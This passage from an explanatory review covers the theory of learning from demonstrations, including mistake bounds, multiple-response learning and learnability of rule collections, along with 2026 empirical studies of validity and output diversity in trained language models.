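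Joshi and colleagues' own learner weights the rules using a method that Kleinberg and colleagues later adapted for their mistake bounds. With N candidate rules, it makes at most log2 N mistakes if all the demonstrations are correct, while a simple majority vote among the rules that still fit can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

The logarithm can still be large. If the candidate rules are all the settings of a scoring model with a billion parameters, each stored in 32 bits, the bound is 32 billion mistakes. The learner would also need to track a weight for every possible setting, which no computer could do. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation could replace maximum likelihood in fine-tuning.

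Answering well can also be easier than imitating a demonstrator faithfully. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer is correct. A learner can answer perfectly without any training, but no amount of data is enough to reproduce how a particular demonstrator distributes answers over all the questions. Similarly, a learner can generate valid strings in the limit without identifying the language that the examples came from.

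When questions come at random from a fixed distribution, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate grows like 1/ε if the demonstrator is always right, and can grow like 1/ε² if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Unlike generation in the limit, this guarantee bounds the number of demonstrations needed, but it allows errors to continue. With ε at 1%, an imitator of a perfect demonstrator could still answer one question in a hundred wrong after training.

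### Several answers at once

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found that the learner can avoid the slower rate if it may give two or more answers and only the best one counts. Suppose one of two answers is right and an imperfect demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A learner that may give both answers doesn't need to know which is right, whereas one that must choose needs on the order of thousands of demonstrations to tell a 52–48 split from a 48–52 one.

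This result helps when a user or a proof checker can pick out the correct answer. It doesn't help an imitator that carries out everything it proposes, because the worst answer matters as much as the best. For example, it may help a system that offers a doctor two treatments to consider, but not if the system administers both.

### Which rules can demonstrations teach?

A finite collection of rules is always learnable from correct demonstrations, but an infinite one may not be. Hanneke and colleagues determined which collections are learnable when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. They also compare learning from demonstrations with learning from the full set of correct answers to each training question.

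A safety version of one of their examples shows the difference. A driver faces infinitely many situations and can wait, turn left or turn right in each. Under every candidate rule except one, waiting is always acceptable and so is exactly one of the turns, but which turn depends on the situation. Under the remaining rule, both turns are always acceptable and waiting never is.

If the demonstrators never wait, their turns fit both kinds of rule. A learner that waits is wrong every time if the exceptional rule is true. A learner that turns has to guess the direction in each new situation, because the turns it has seen follow no reliable pattern. More demonstrations don't solve the problem, but one full set or a single answer to the question "Is waiting acceptable here?" does. Doing nothing is therefore not always the safe default it was in Lindner and colleagues' simulation.

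Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for their model, a collection is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets. The intersections must be learnable because the demonstrator may give only answers that several rules all accept. The learner then can't tell which of those rules is true, so it has to find answers that satisfy them all. These intersections play the same role as closure does in generation.

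The number ℓ + 1 also has a short explanation. Suppose several sets, each with at most ℓ answers, have no answer in common. We can choose one of them and, for each of its answers, another set that lacks that answer. This gives at most ℓ + 1 sets with no answer in common.

Learning from demonstrations can also require many more examples than learning from full sets of correct answers. In the worst case, when each question has ℓ correct answers, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 2^ℓ, or eight when ℓ is three, while the number of full sets needed only roughly doubles.

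The theorem requires a fixed limit on the number of correct answers, and open-ended behaviour may not have one. Hanneke and colleagues show that without such a limit, no measure based on the finite parts of a collection can determine which collections are learnable.

### Validity and diversity in trained language models

Several studies from 2026 measure how well language models combine valid and varied output. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. The paper defines validity as the probability that a model gives a valid response, and diversity as how evenly the model's valid responses cover the set of valid answers. If a question has 100 valid answers and the model divides its valid responses evenly among five of them, its diversity is 5%. In one example, GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

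Systems that run language models often discard the less likely tokens at each step. This works well only if the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones. To test whether they do, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced models to continue with different tokens, let them complete the text, and used another language model to judge the results. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so a cutoff strict enough to exclude the invalid ones also discards many valid ones.

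They repeated the test with ten combinations of prompts and partial responses, following the choices for up to three tokens. Even the best cutoff involved a trade-off that worsened with each additional token. Such losses multiply over a long text. If a cutoff removes 10% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the valid texts remain.

Larger models did only slightly better. The researchers tested nine model sizes from three families and measured what share of valid continuations remained when 80% of the tokens kept were valid. That share stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

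Post-training often reduces variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that developers' released instruction-tuned models wrote stories with much less variety of meaning than the corresponding base models. With most prompting methods, the instruction-tuned models' variety fell further as model size increased.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures the output diversity of 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks in four ways. When diversity fell depended on the training data. Versions trained to reason step by step lost more diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while versions trained to follow instructions lost more in the next stage, which trains on preferences between responses.

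Validity and variety do not always conflict, however. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of this research, includes two 2025 studies with opposite results. Shypula and colleagues found that training code-writing models on preferences reduced variety in wording and syntax but increased the variety of working programs, mainly because more of the programs were valid. But Sorensen and colleagues found that on tasks with many checkable answers, instruction-tuned models covered fewer of the valid ones.

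These measurements resemble the tension between validity and breadth in the theory, but they don't confirm the theorems. The impossibility results apply to learners that must eventually stop making errors, whatever the target language and the order of examples, while still covering all or nearly all of an infinite language. The experiments measure error rates and variety in particular models and training data, so a model with a low error rate and high variety would not contradict the theorems.

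The causes may also be different. A generator in the limit can lose breadth because it cannot tell which candidate is K. This can't explain why a model keeps naming the same city, since the list of cities is finite and the model has seen many of their names. The Olmo results suggest that the choice of training data matters, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace much of the loss of breadth to how models distribute probability among tokens. The theory also doesn't require such narrow output, because for every countable collection a generator can become valid and still cover half of K.
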